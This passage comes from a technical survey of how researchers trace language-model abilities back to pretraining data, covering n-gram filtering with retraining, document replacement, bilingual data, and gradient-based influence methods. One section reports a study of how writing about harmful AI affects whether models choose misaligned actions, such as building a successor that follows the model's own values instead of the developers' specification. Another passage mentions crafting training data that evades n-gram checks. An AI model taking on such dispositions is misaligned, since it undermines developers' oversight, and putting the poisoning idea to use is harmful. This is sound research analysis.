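MAUVE and the similarity to the closest document should both be higher for tasks that resemble the corpus, but they were also negatively correlated across tasks (−0.48 for C4 and −0.38 for the Pile). These correlations weren't significant either, but they give no reason to think the two measures capture the same thing. A claim that a test is "similar to the training data" therefore means little unless it specifies the measure.

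Similarity to the pretraining corpus did matter when the task stayed the same. Yauney and colleagues had Pythia classify forum posts as about bicycles or theoretical computer science, and accuracy fell as they translated more of each post out of English. When they had it classify the same posts as made before or after noon, it did no better than chance, even though the text was just as similar to the corpus.

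Yauney and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the assumption. They tested models of up to about seven billion parameters, and all the benchmarks may resemble the corpora too closely for differences to show. *LMD3* (2024) disputes their pessimism and argues that the right measure of similarity can explain a good deal of the variation in performance.

Their findings are compatible with those of Kandpal and colleagues. A page about another Italian poet's birthplace may closely resemble a question about Dante's birthplace without mentioning Florence, and such a page wouldn't help a model answer the question.

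### GPT-3 and a stand-in corpus

*From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile* (Coil and Shwartz, 2023) examines how much GPT-3 copies from its training data. Coil and Shwartz asked the model to explain 110 established noun compounds, such as "access road", and 105 rare or new ones, such as "chocolate crocodile". Human judges accepted 95.6% of its explanations of the established compounds and 83.8% of its explanations of the rare or new ones.

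OpenAI has not released GPT-3's training corpus, so Coil and Shwartz searched C4 for every sequence of three, four or five words in the explanations. They found 34% to 94% of these sequences, depending on the sequence length and the group of explanations. Sequences from correct explanations were more likely to occur in C4 than those from incorrect ones for established compounds, but less likely for rare compounds. One incorrect explanation described a chocolate crocodile as "A large, aggressive freshwater reptile native to Africa", which is a fluent description of an ordinary crocodile.

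Coil and Shwartz conclude that GPT-3 succeeds largely by copying definitions or parts of them. The overlap doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because matching word sequences this short are common even in text that nobody copied, as Liu, Min and colleagues found with the Pile.

Finding a run in C4 is also weak evidence of whether an explanation is correct. For the established compounds, 97% of the runs found there came from correct explanations, close to the 95.6% of all explanations that were correct. For the rare compounds, the figures were 80% and 83.8%.

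Coil and Shwartz used C4 because it was the closest available match to GPT-3's training data. That data also included books and other sources, so a phrase missing from C4 may still have been in it. They also used C4 to choose the rare compounds, so some of these may have been less rare in the text GPT-3 saw.

A stand-in corpus is more reliable for ranking facts by how common they are. Kandpal and colleagues compared their counts for TriviaQA questions across five corpora and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so a fact that many documents mention in one corpus is usually common in the others too. They also used a stand-in corpus for GPT-3, scaling up counts from OpenWebText, but put the results in an appendix because of the uncertainty.

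A stand-in corpus can be unreliable for rare facts even when its counts correlate highly with those from other corpora. OpenWebText is about 21 times smaller than the Pile. If 10 documents in the Pile mention a fact and OpenWebText covers it in the same proportion, we would expect about 0.5 documents in OpenWebText to mention it. The chance of finding none is then about 62%, and scaling for corpus size can't correct a count of zero.

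### Frequency and wider coverage

Even with the right corpus, a count can predict accuracy without measuring what the model learned from. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of documents that mention the question's entity and with the number that mention the answer. But among questions for which fewer than five documents mention both, neither count was related to accuracy. The researchers explain that common entities occur together with other entities more often, so the two counts predicted accuracy only because they rose with the number of documents that mention both.

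The number of documents that mention both entities could itself correlate with another factor, such as fame. A famous poet has more biographies, translations and pages about his city than an obscure poet does, and a model could learn from any of these.

The problem is greater for exact strings. Suppose that 1,000 documents make it clear which river a famous city lies on, and 10 do so for Velmora. If one in ten of each uses the exact sentence a researcher searches for, the search returns 100 hits for the city and one for Velmora. A model that learned only from the other documents would still have 900 for the city and nine for Velmora, so it would probably do better on the city. Accuracy would rise with the number of hits even though the model had learned nothing from them. To find out whether the hits matter, a researcher has to remove them and retrain the model.

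## Experiments that remove matching text and train again

If a search has found all the text responsible for an ability, a model trained without that text should lack the ability. Researchers can test this by deleting the matching documents, training a new model the same way on the rest, and comparing it with the original. Apart from chance variation between training runs, any difference between the two models comes from the change in the data, whereas a correlation between search hits and accuracy may have another cause.

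Deleting all the hits at once also accounts for redundancy, such as the dozen other pages that made up for the missing angling guide. If a model retrained without the hits still gives the right answer, either the search missed text that teaches the answer or the model can work it out from text about other things. If the model no longer gives the right answer, something in the deleted documents mattered, though not necessarily the words that matched.

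Removing matching text and training again shows whether a model needed that text, while fine-tuning on semantic duplicates, as Spiesberger and colleagues did, shows only that the added text can teach a model something. Training a leading model again would cost far too much, so these experiments use small models or repeat only part of the training.

### Verbatim completion after filtering

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested whether a model that recites a long passage word for word must have had that passage in its training data. They deleted passages that a model could recite and trained it again.

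They needed a definition of "in the training data", and they used shared n-grams. A sequence *x* is an n-gram member of a dataset *D* if it has at least one run of *n* tokens in common with some text in *D*:

$$\text{there is a } d\in D \text{ such that } \text{n-grams}(x)\cap\text{n-grams}(d)\neq\varnothing$$

With *n* set to 50, only exact copies of a 50-token sequence count as matches, while with *n* set to 5, any text that shares five consecutive tokens with the sequence counts. Finding no matches even at *n* = 5 is about the strongest evidence of absence that string matching can give.

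The experiment had four steps:

1. Train models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens sampled from FineWeb-Edu. The models had the design of GPT-2 and ranged from about 300 million to 2.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network).
2. Take the first 50 tokens of every training document, give the model the first 25, and check whether it continues with exactly the other 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did this for 151,598 sequences.
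3. Slide a 50-token window along the whole corpus and delete every window that shares an n-gram with any of these sequences.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the filtered corpus and repeat the test on the same sequences.

The table shows the percentage of sequences that the new models still completed word for word.

| Shortest match deleted | Tokens left in the corpus | 304M | 774M | 1.6B | 2.8B |
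|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copies) | 99.95% | 47.9 | 40.1 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
| 20 tokens | 99.4% | 9.8 | 9.2 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| 10 tokens | 98.4% | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 5 tokens | 69.1% | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

After exact filtering, the 1.6-billion-parameter model still completed about 60,700 sequences that no longer appeared in its training data. Someone who searched that data for one of them would find nothing and might conclude that the model had generalised.

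In many cases the model had seen a near-duplicate. One deleted sequence quotes the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. The filtered corpus still contained the amendment with "state" instead of "State" and no comma after "prosecutions", which was enough to get past the filter. Other deleted sequences are boilerplate, such as a genealogy site's page on the origin and crest of the Irish McSweeney family. The site has similar pages for other surnames, so the model can complete the McSweeney page without having seen it, using the name from the prompt and the template from the other pages.

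The stricter filters removed most near-duplicates. Most of the remaining completions continue a predictable pattern, such as the alphabet at the top of a glossary, a ten times table, or a list of dates with their days of the week. A model that has seen many such lists can continue a new one, so no particular source document explains these completions.

One example, a list of US presidents with their terms of office, belongs to neither group. Even after training on data that had gone through the 5-gram filter, the model continued the list from Washington and Adams to Jefferson and Madison with the correct years. The years don't follow from the pattern of the layout, so the model presumably learned them from pages that give the same facts in other words and share no run of five tokens with the list.

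Liu and colleagues found no creative generalisation, by which they mean a completion that goes beyond reconstructing similar texts or continuing a recognisable pattern. For a few random sequences, they searched the corpus for passages that differed by fewer than 20 token edits and found some every time. The search took too much computation to run on more sequences. Twenty edits is a loose limit for a 50-token sequence. For example, the search matched a numbered list of competition problems to a numbered list of articles, which has the same pattern but isn't really a copy. The experiment could also hardly have detected creativity, since it counts only word-for-word reproduction of existing text.

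To check that stricter filtering left mostly patterns, they gave the same prompts to GPT-2 XL and to a model trained on a separate part of the data. They reasoned that models trained on different text would agree mainly on predictable sequences. Agreement rose as the filter got stricter, and Gemini 1.5 Pro also classified more of the sequences as patterns. But agreement is weak evidence on its own, because both models could have trained on copies of famous quotations and boilerplate, which occur all over the web.

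The researchers tested only the openings of documents, where websites often put standard text, so the 40% figure doesn't apply to memorised text in general. The other 60% didn't necessarily depend on exact copies, since a second training run on unchanged data might also fail to complete some of the same sequences. The fall from 40% to 2.6% is more informative. The 10-gram filter removed only 1.6% of the corpus, so the loss of training data can't explain much of that fall. The 5-gram result is harder to interpret because that filter removed 31%.

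Liu and colleagues report similar results for sequences of 100 tokens, but their four percentages exactly match those for the 1.6-billion-parameter model at 50 tokens, which looks like a copying error. They also showed that someone can deliberately build training data that passes an n-gram check and still makes a model complete a chosen text.

### Removing the documents behind a fact

A model can state a fact correctly without being able to reproduce any training text about it word for word. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested whether common search methods find the documents from which a model learns facts.

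For the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, they started from its developers' published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. For the 1-billion-parameter version, they repeated the first 10,000 steps of training and saved a checkpoint every 500 steps. They picked facts that the model first got right at one checkpoint and kept getting right afterwards. They then returned to the previous checkpoint, replaced the matching documents in the training data between the two checkpoints, and repeated that part of training. In over 96% of cases the replacement had exactly as many tokens as the original, so the rest of the data stayed in the same order.

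The first set of facts consisted of pairs, such as Puerto Maldonado and its country, Peru. Nadkarni and colleagues used WIMBD to find every document in the stretch that contained both names. Replacing these documents, which made up 0.5–4.7% of the total, lowered the model's accuracy. But accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for that type of fact, so the model evidently had other sources for these facts.

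The results were similar whether the replacements were unrelated or expressed the same type of fact about other places and people. The model therefore needed documents about this particular pair, not just documents stating which countries other towns are in.

Next they replaced every document that contained either name. Accuracy fell to the baseline, and they concluded that documents mentioning the entities had caused the learning, including those that mentioned only one of them. A page about Puerto Maldonado could teach a model that the town is in Peru without using the country's name. Alternatively, because the test ranks the candidate answers by probability, a model trained for hundreds of steps without the word "Peru" may rank it lower whatever it knows about the town. The replacement affected 17.3–43.7% of the documents, but accuracy on all the other facts hardly changed, so it didn't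 damage the model generally.

For more complex questions, the researchers used the multiple-choice test MMLU and two multiple-choice science tests, OpenBookQA and SciQ. These questions often have no pair of names to search for. One OpenBookQA question, for example, is which of plants, mushrooms, bacteria and robots doesn't eliminate waste. The researchers therefore searched with each question and its correct answer, using either BM25 or an embedding method called Dense Passage Retriever, and replaced the 1,000 highest-ranked documents for each question.

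The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column shows how much of the model's lead over the baseline disappeared when it was retrained without the BM25 hits.

| Model and test | Original documents | BM25 hits replaced | Embedding hits replaced | Baseline | Share of lead lost (BM25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.9 | 22% |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 | 27.6 | 30% |
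| 1B, SciQ | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 | 25.0 | 64% |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 | 26.9 | 66% |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 | 27.6 | 25% |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 54% |

Replacing the BM25 hits left between 34% and 78% of the lead, and replacing the embedding hits left between 52% and 94%.

The first column of results shows how much training runs vary. The researchers chose only questions that the original model had answered correctly. When they repeated the same stretch of training with the same documents in the same order, the retrained model got 10–22% of them wrong. They attribute this to small differences in how calculations run across many processors. Without this comparison, they would have blamed the missing documents for the whole drop.

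Poor search results are one reason so much knowledge remained. The researchers had GPT-5 read the 20 highest-ranked documents for each question. Depending on the test and the search method, only 9.8–61.3% contained enough information to answer the question. For "What do herpetologists study?", BM25 returned a page on how to tell amphibians from reptiles, which never mentions herpetologists. Human checks agreed only moderately with GPT-5's judgments but showed a similar overall pattern. In exploratory runs, replacing 2,000 documents per question instead of 1,000 changed the results little, so the missing sources probably weren't ranked just below the top 1,000.

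The other main reason is that the researchers changed only the last stretch of training before the model got a question right. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this was 150 steps out of 2,150, or about 7% of its training up to that point. The model could have learned most of what it needed before then. The experiment can't separate this earlier learning from the effect of documents that the search missed, so the 34–78% is not an estimate of the search's failure rate.

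Removing matches from the whole corpus would solve this problem, but it can take out a lot of data. Nadkarni and colleagues point out that Kandpal and colleagues removed 30% of the pretraining data when they did this for some of their trivia questions. A cut that large can change how often a model sees certain words and subjects, which might also affect its answers.

Nadkarni and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They took questions that the model would learn in the next stretch of training and moved the matching documents earlier in training. When they moved BM25 hits, the larger model's score rose from 11.9% to 59.4% on SciQ and from 13.6% to 53.7% on MMLU. The hits helped the model learn the answers earlier, although they weren't enough for it to learn all of them.

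BM25 hits had a larger effect than embedding hits in every comparison, and GPT-5 judged more of the BM25 hits relevant. The difference may be due more to this embedding method, which dates from 2020, than to searching by meaning in general.

### Bilingual text and translation

Some abilities come from a type of text that has no characteristic wording. PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, could translate even though its developers hadn't deliberately trained it on translations. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for translations accidentally included in PaLM's 780 billion tokens of training data.

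A web page can show a French paragraph followed by its English version without any label, so there is no phrase to search for. Briakou and colleagues used a language detector that assigns a language to every token. They counted text as bilingual if it contained a continuous run of English and a continuous run of another language, and found that 1.4% of the training text, counted in pieces of up to 2,048 tokens, was bilingual.

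They read 100 of the English-French pieces. Twenty contained translations, and another 20 contained related material, such as a summary in the other language. In 55, the English and French text had no such connection. Some of these were bibliographies with foreign titles, and others were pages where unrelated texts happened to appear together. The remaining five were errors by the detector.

To find translations automatically, the researchers split each bilingual piece into sentences and converted each sentence into a vector, using a model that gives translations similar vectors. They then matched each sentence in the less common language with the sentence in the other language that had the closest vector. This produced over 30 million sentence pairs in 44 languages, from 0.34% of the training text.

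A phrase search would have found almost none of these pairs. The researchers looked for common labels in front of them, such as "French:", "FR:", "Français:" and "Traduction:", and found about 4,300, roughly one for every 7,000 pairs. The labels also helped with prompting. When the researchers prompted PaLM with a language's own name for itself instead of the English name, its translations out of English improved by 14 points on a 100-point scale, mainly because it wrote in the right language more often.

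To find out whether the translations mattered, the researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on samples of PaLM's data. They removed translations first, then the other bilingual text, then everything not in English. Each time, they replaced the removed text with text from the next category to keep the amount of training the same. The table shows BLEU scores for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, without worked examples in the prompt. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

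| Training data | 1B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| All text | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Translations replaced by other bilingual text | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| All bilingual text replaced by text in one language | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Text with translations made up 0.5% of the data, but removing it before training cut the smaller model's score by more than half. The replacement text was also bilingual, so the drop can't be due to training on less foreign text. Removing translations had a much smaller effect on the larger model. With five worked examples in the prompt, the smaller model scored 5.9 points lower when trained without translations, and the larger one scored 3.0 points lower.

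The last row shows how an imperfect filter limits what removing text can establish. The larger model scored 17.3 after training on supposedly English text, and it could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet. It may have learned from foreign sentences that the language detector missed, or it may have relied on English words resembling those in related languages. Briakou and colleagues mention both possibilities, but the experiment can't distinguish between them. They aimed to remove most of each type of text rather than all of it, and their method couldn't detect translations shorter than a sentence, such as glossary entries.

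It is also unclear how much PaLM itself depended on these translations. The effect was considerably smaller in the test model with 8 billion parameters than in the one with 1 billion, and PaLM is nearly 70 times larger than the 8-billion-parameter model.

### Writing about AI and a model's choices

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, removed training text to study a disposition instead of an ability. They asked whether a model is more likely to choose harmful actions because its training data contains so much writing about harmful AI.

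The researchers measured this with 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. One action is aligned, meaning it respects the developers' intentions, and the other is misaligned. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor follow either the official specification or the model's own values. The researchers told the model it was an AI assistant and recorded how often it chose the misaligned action.

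A keyword filter removed writing about AI. Some terms were enough to remove a document on their own, including "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" and "transformer", the name of a type of neural network. Otherwise, the filter removed a document only if it contained both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a negative or threatening term, such as "kills" or "dangerous". The two words could be anywhere in the document. The filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the data for a later stage.

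Tice and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data. They trained two more models on unfiltered data plus artificial documents, one with documents in which AI systems chose misaligned actions and the other with documents in which they chose aligned ones. The artificial documents made up about 1% of the total data. The researchers based them on the questions they had drawn from articles, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question, and wrote none for the questions from a textbook. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

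| Training data | Questions from articles | Questions from a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned examples | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus aligned examples | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model chose the misaligned action less often, so something in the deleted text seems to have made a difference. The filter was deliberately broad, which makes it hard to say what. Its terms included "transformer", which is also a word for electrical equipment, and "dangerous", which could easily appear in a news report about a robot that finds landmines. One flagged document is a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a course on networking. The filter also removed neutral technical writing, so the result doesn't show whether stories about hostile machines matter more than other text about AI.

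The filter's recall is also uncertain. Tice and colleagues adjusted their keywords until the filter caught all 230 documents about hostile AI or similar entities in a set they had labelled by hand. This isn't an independent test of recall, because they used the same documents to choose the keywords. They had also gathered the set mainly from pages containing science-fiction terms and from collections of writing on AI safety. A story about a treacherous machine that uses none of the usual vocabulary would probably be missing from the set and get past the filter. The filtered model's remaining 31% could come from such stories, from the way people behave in ordinary fiction, or from guessing.

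Choosing answers by position could also account for part of the difference between the two models. The researchers presented every question in both orders, so a model that chooses this way picks the misaligned action half the time. The unfiltered model favoured one position more than the others did, which would push its score towards 50% regardless of how it would otherwise answer.

Each full training run took about 20,000 hours of processor time and cost around $35,000, so Tice and colleagues trained each model only once. Their error bars show how much the results vary with the wording of the prompt, but not how much they vary between training runs. They cite research that found training fairly stable from one run to the next, and the gap of 14 to 18 points is large. Still, a second pair of models would make the effect of the filter more certain.

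Adding aligned examples had a much larger effect than removing text about AI, and the effect also appeared on the textbook questions. This is good evidence that such documents can influence a model's choices. Adding misaligned examples had a small effect that didn't appear on those questions. After identical post-training, the model trained with the misaligned examples chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered model.

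## Text matching compared with estimates of training influence

Retraining a model without a document is the most direct test of whether that document mattered, but nobody can retrain a large model for every document in its corpus. Gradient-based attribution methods use a single trained model to estimate what retraining would show. They can rank the same documents as a text search, so researchers can compare the two rankings.

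### The influence formula

The loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. The gradient of the loss lists, for each of the model's parameters, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training on a document moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the document's gradient. If that gradient points roughly the same way as the gradient of a query (a prompt together with the model's answer), training on the document also makes the answer more probable.

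Predicting the effect of removing a document takes one more step. Suppose that training has found the parameters at which the average loss over all *N* documents is lowest, so that the gradient of this average is zero. Now give one document *d* a small extra weight ε. The lowest point shifts by a small amount Δ. This shift changes the gradient of the average loss from zero to *H*Δ, where *H*, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. The extra weight adds ε∇*L*(*d*), and at the new lowest point the two terms cancel:

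$$H\Delta+\varepsilon\nabla L(d)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta=-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(d)$$

Removing the document corresponds to ε = −1/*N*. The loss on the query *q* therefore rises by approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(d)$$

The query gradient shows which parameters the answer depends on, and the training gradient shows which parameters the document would change. The inverse Hessian determines how far they would move. One document can move a parameter a long way if the loss is nearly flat along it, but hardly at all if the loss curves steeply, because the rest of the corpus then constrains that parameter.

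In this example, a model has two parameters and twenty training documents, including those about Velmora. The curvature is 10 for the first parameter and 0.25 for the second, and the two don't interact. The query is "Velmora lies on the river Tesk", and the model gives "Tesk" a probability of 0.61. The query's gradient is (2, 1) and the railway timetable's is (0.7, 2.3), so the formula gives (2 × 0.7)/10 + (1 × 2.3)/0.25 = 9.34 for the timetable. Dividing by the twenty documents gives 0.467, the predicted rise in the query's loss if the timetable were left out of training.

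| Document | Gradient | Product with the query gradient | Product after dividing by curvature | Predicted probability of "Tesk" without the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School quiz | (2, 0) | 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Angling guide | (0.2, 0) | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| Railway timetable | (0.7, 2.3) | 3.7 | 9.34 | 0.38 |
| Page that puts Velmora on the Orn | (−1, −1) | −3 | −4.20 | 0.75 |

With these invented gradients, the formula reproduces the earlier example's probabilities after retraining. With a real model, it would only approximate them. The plain product ranks the quiz first, but the quiz's gradient affects a parameter that the other documents tightly constrain. The guide has a tiny gradient because the model already predicts its content well, having learned it from a dozen other pages. The last page has a negative score, so "Tesk" would become more probable without it.

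A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to compute or store, so every practical method approximates it. EK-FAC, one of the more accurate approximations, assumes among other things that the layers are independent. Real training also stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so the derivation of influence estimates has to be modified.

### TrackStar and the tail-patch test

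Chang and colleagues developed a method called TrackStar that can score every passage in a large corpus. It turns the gradient of each text *z* into a shorter, corrected vector

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

and scores a passage by the cosine similarity between its vector and the query's. The formula makes four changes to the raw gradient:

- Some parameters have large gradients for almost any text and would dominate the comparison. Dividing by √*V*, the typical size of each parameter's gradient, evens them out.
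- *P* is a random projection that compresses billions of components into 65,536 numbers while roughly preserving the products between vectors. TrackStar computes these numbers once per passage and reuses them for every query.
- *R* approximates the Hessian. Since *R*^(−1/2) appears in both vectors, their product contains *R*⁻¹, as in the influence formula. Chang and colleagues estimate *R* partly from the test queries themselves, which reduces the weight of whatever the queries have in common. Without this, passages that merely resemble the prompt template ("is located in the following country") rank high for many facts.
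- Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors. This keeps long, irrelevant passages with large gradients from appearing near the top for every query.

The last correction also discards the length of each gradient. In the Velmora example, the gradients of the quiz and the guide point the same way, so both get a cosine of 0.30 even though the quiz's gradient is ten times as long. The timetable still comes first, with 0.97. A TrackStar score can therefore rank documents, but it no longer estimates how much the loss would rise without them.

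To check the rankings, Chang and colleagues used a test they call tail-patching. They trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They averaged this change over the top ten passages for each fact.

Tail-patching takes much less compute than retraining, but it measures the effect of training on a passage the model may already have learned, rather than the effect of leaving that passage out of training. The test also somewhat favours gradient methods such as TrackStar, which compares passages' gradients, because a training step changes the parameters according to the passage's gradient.

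### Passages that state a fact and passages that change the model

Chang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on two passes through English C4, a corpus of 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. They tested it on 5,415 facts, such as the country in which Carleton College is located. They first searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, where an average of 2.5 sentences were labelled as stating each fact. They then searched all of C4 and used another model to judge whether a passage stated the fact. In a hand check of 200 passages, that model wrongly accepted 13% and wrongly rejected 11%.

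In the table, "found in top 10" is the share of facts stated in at least one of the top ten passages. Gecko is an embedding search.

| Text searched | Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Found in top 10 | Change in the answer's probability (tail-patch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 0.592 | 77.3% | +0.41% |
| | Gecko | 0.620 | 79.4% | +0.31% |
| | TRAK | 0.001 | 0.1% | −0.02% |
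| | TrackStar | 0.365 | 49.6% | +0.90% |
| | Sentences labelled as stating the fact | – | – | +0.52% |
| All of C4 | BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| | Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| | TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 is much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but on C4, TrackStar's passages change the model's answer two and a half times as much. BM25's mistakes don't explain the gap, because even the sentences labelled as stating the fact had less effect than TrackStar's passages. The test is biased towards gradient methods, but that can't be the whole explanation, since TRAK also uses gradients and its passages had no positive effect.

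Text search still finds passages that affect models' answers. The passages BM25 retrieved raised the probability of the right answer, and Nadkarni and colleagues found that models lost some accuracy when retrained without such passages.

The two kinds of relevance overlap more in better models. Chang and colleagues compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters at several points in training. TrackStar found more passages that state the fact for larger models and for those trained on more text. The gap was still large at 8 billion parameters, and the experiment doesn't show whether it closes in the much larger models that most people use.

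For facts that C4 covers moderately well, with 100 to 1,000 passages mentioning both names, about 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact. Another 40% matched at least part of one of the names. Several kinds of passage were influential without stating the fact:

- Some passages share a name with the subject. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage is about Alemayehu Mariam, a professor in California. The model may guess Addis Ababa from the first name.
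- Some repeat a common answer. When the model wrongly predicted that something called "Présent" is in English, one of the top passages was a website notice repeating "this entry is only available in English".
- Others support the answer indirectly. For the native language of a man named van Sheltema, the top passage says he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess.
- A few are noise. For the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage advertises a podcast about comics and games.

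TrackStar found fewer supporting passages for the most common facts, those with at least 10,000 passages. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learned these facts early, so their gradients were small by the end of training, when TrackStar measures them. Faulty test questions also contributed to the drop.

They also looked at 1,592 questions that the model got wrong. For 28.5% of these, TrackStar found a passage that supported the model's answer, often because the answer was also correct. For example, the model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom instead of Australia, and there is a Victoria Park in London. Most of the other influential passages matched only part of a name, which suggests that the model was guessing. In such cases, a search for text stating the wrong answer would often find nothing, even though the training data had led to the error.

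### Documents that teach a method

If a model solves a problem by a general method, the documents that influenced its answer needn't contain that answer. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated slopes. The researchers used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each by their estimated influence on each answer, including its written steps.

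For 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents. This almost never happened for mathematical questions, even when the answer appeared elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents for mathematical questions tended to show how to do the calculation. For most slope questions, the top 100 included several documents that gave a procedure for finding a slope, as a formula or as code.

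In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document that influenced the answer to one mathematical question also tended to influence answers to others of the same type. This did not hold for factual questions. The correlation for mathematical questions is what one would expect if the models had learned a method that works with any numbers, although part of it could come from wording that the answers share. Individual documents also had less influence on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer.

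These results weaken the case for searching a corpus for the answer to a maths question. However, the 5 million documents are only a sample of the pretraining data, containing 2.5 billion tokens. If a question and its worked solution occurred once in the full corpus, the sample would probably have missed them. Ruis and colleagues also chose easy types of question, which the models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. The models could behave differently on harder problems.

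The calculation required several compromises. Ruis and colleagues measured document gradients on the base models but generated answers with fine-tuned versions, and they included only some of the parameters. They estimated influence on the probability of an answer rather than on accuracy, because nobody had shown that the formula predicts accuracy. In a smaller experiment, they removed the most influential documents from a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data and trained it again. Accuracy fell more than when they removed random documents or those with the most similar gradients. That supports the method for fine-tuning, but they couldn't repeat the check for pretraining.

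### Tests that weaken word overlap

BM25's success at finding facts depends partly on the test. A question about Carleton College shares a distinctive name with nearly every page that answers it. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this advantage in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods. They took facts whose answers came from a small set of names and replaced the answer in half of the training examples for each name, for instance changing "Microsoft" to "Google". They fine-tuned models on the altered data and kept the held-out questions for which the models consistently gave the replacement answer. They then tested how well each method found the training examples responsible for those answers.

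The table shows the share of relevant examples that each method ranked in its top 50. Representation similarity compares the model's internal vectors for two texts and doesn't use gradients.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
| Representation similarity | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Plain gradient product | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 |
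| Gradient cosine | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.485 | Not run |

BM25 came last on the two small models, and on the large one it beat only the plain gradient product. That result is an exception to Jiao and colleagues' conclusion that attribution methods consistently beat BM25 in this setting. On the large model, comparing internal vectors worked as well as comparing gradients, so much of the improvement over BM25 may come from comparing more than words rather than from estimating influence.

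Gradient methods can also give high scores to text that is similar but not influential. In another DATE-LM test, the task was to find a few harmful examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. A gradient method called LESS scored 0.704 on Pythia (a perfect ranking scores 1). When Jiao and colleagues added examples in which a model politely refuses a harmful request, the score fell to 0.515, because the refusals resemble the harmful examples in style. The score of a classifier trained to recognise harmful text fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. No method was best at every task in the benchmark.

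Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, made word overlap less useful in a different way. They generated 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that don't exist, and continued pretraining nine models on them. Each article had paraphrases and "anti-documents", which keep its topic, name and style but omit or change the facts needed to answer the test questions. They also disguised some of the questions, for example by wrapping them in a role-play scenario or surrounding them with irrelevant text.

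Li and colleagues tested eleven standard search methods, all of them embedding searches or MinHash. The best put a correct source in its top ten for 37.3% of questions on average. A method that combined text similarity with the model's internal activity reached 42.3%, and a ranking model that Li and colleagues trained reached 52.2%. They tested neither BM25 nor gradient methods, so their results don't show which of those is better. Training the ranking model also required answers with known sources, which researchers rarely have for a real corpus.

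DataDignity measures factual support, and Li and colleagues describe influence as a separate, complementary question. The models also trained on the anti-documents, so an anti-document could have strengthened the link between a name and an answer, as the railway timetable does for Velmora and the Tesk. The benchmark would still count that document as a wrong result.

### Redundant documents and look-alikes

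Gradient methods mostly beat BM25 in *DATE-LM*, but BM25 was better at finding facts in the experiments by Chang and colleagues. The benchmarks differ in too many ways to show why the results disagree. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* addresses this by changing one property of the training data at a time. It fine-tunes a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value, and varies how many documents teach each fact.

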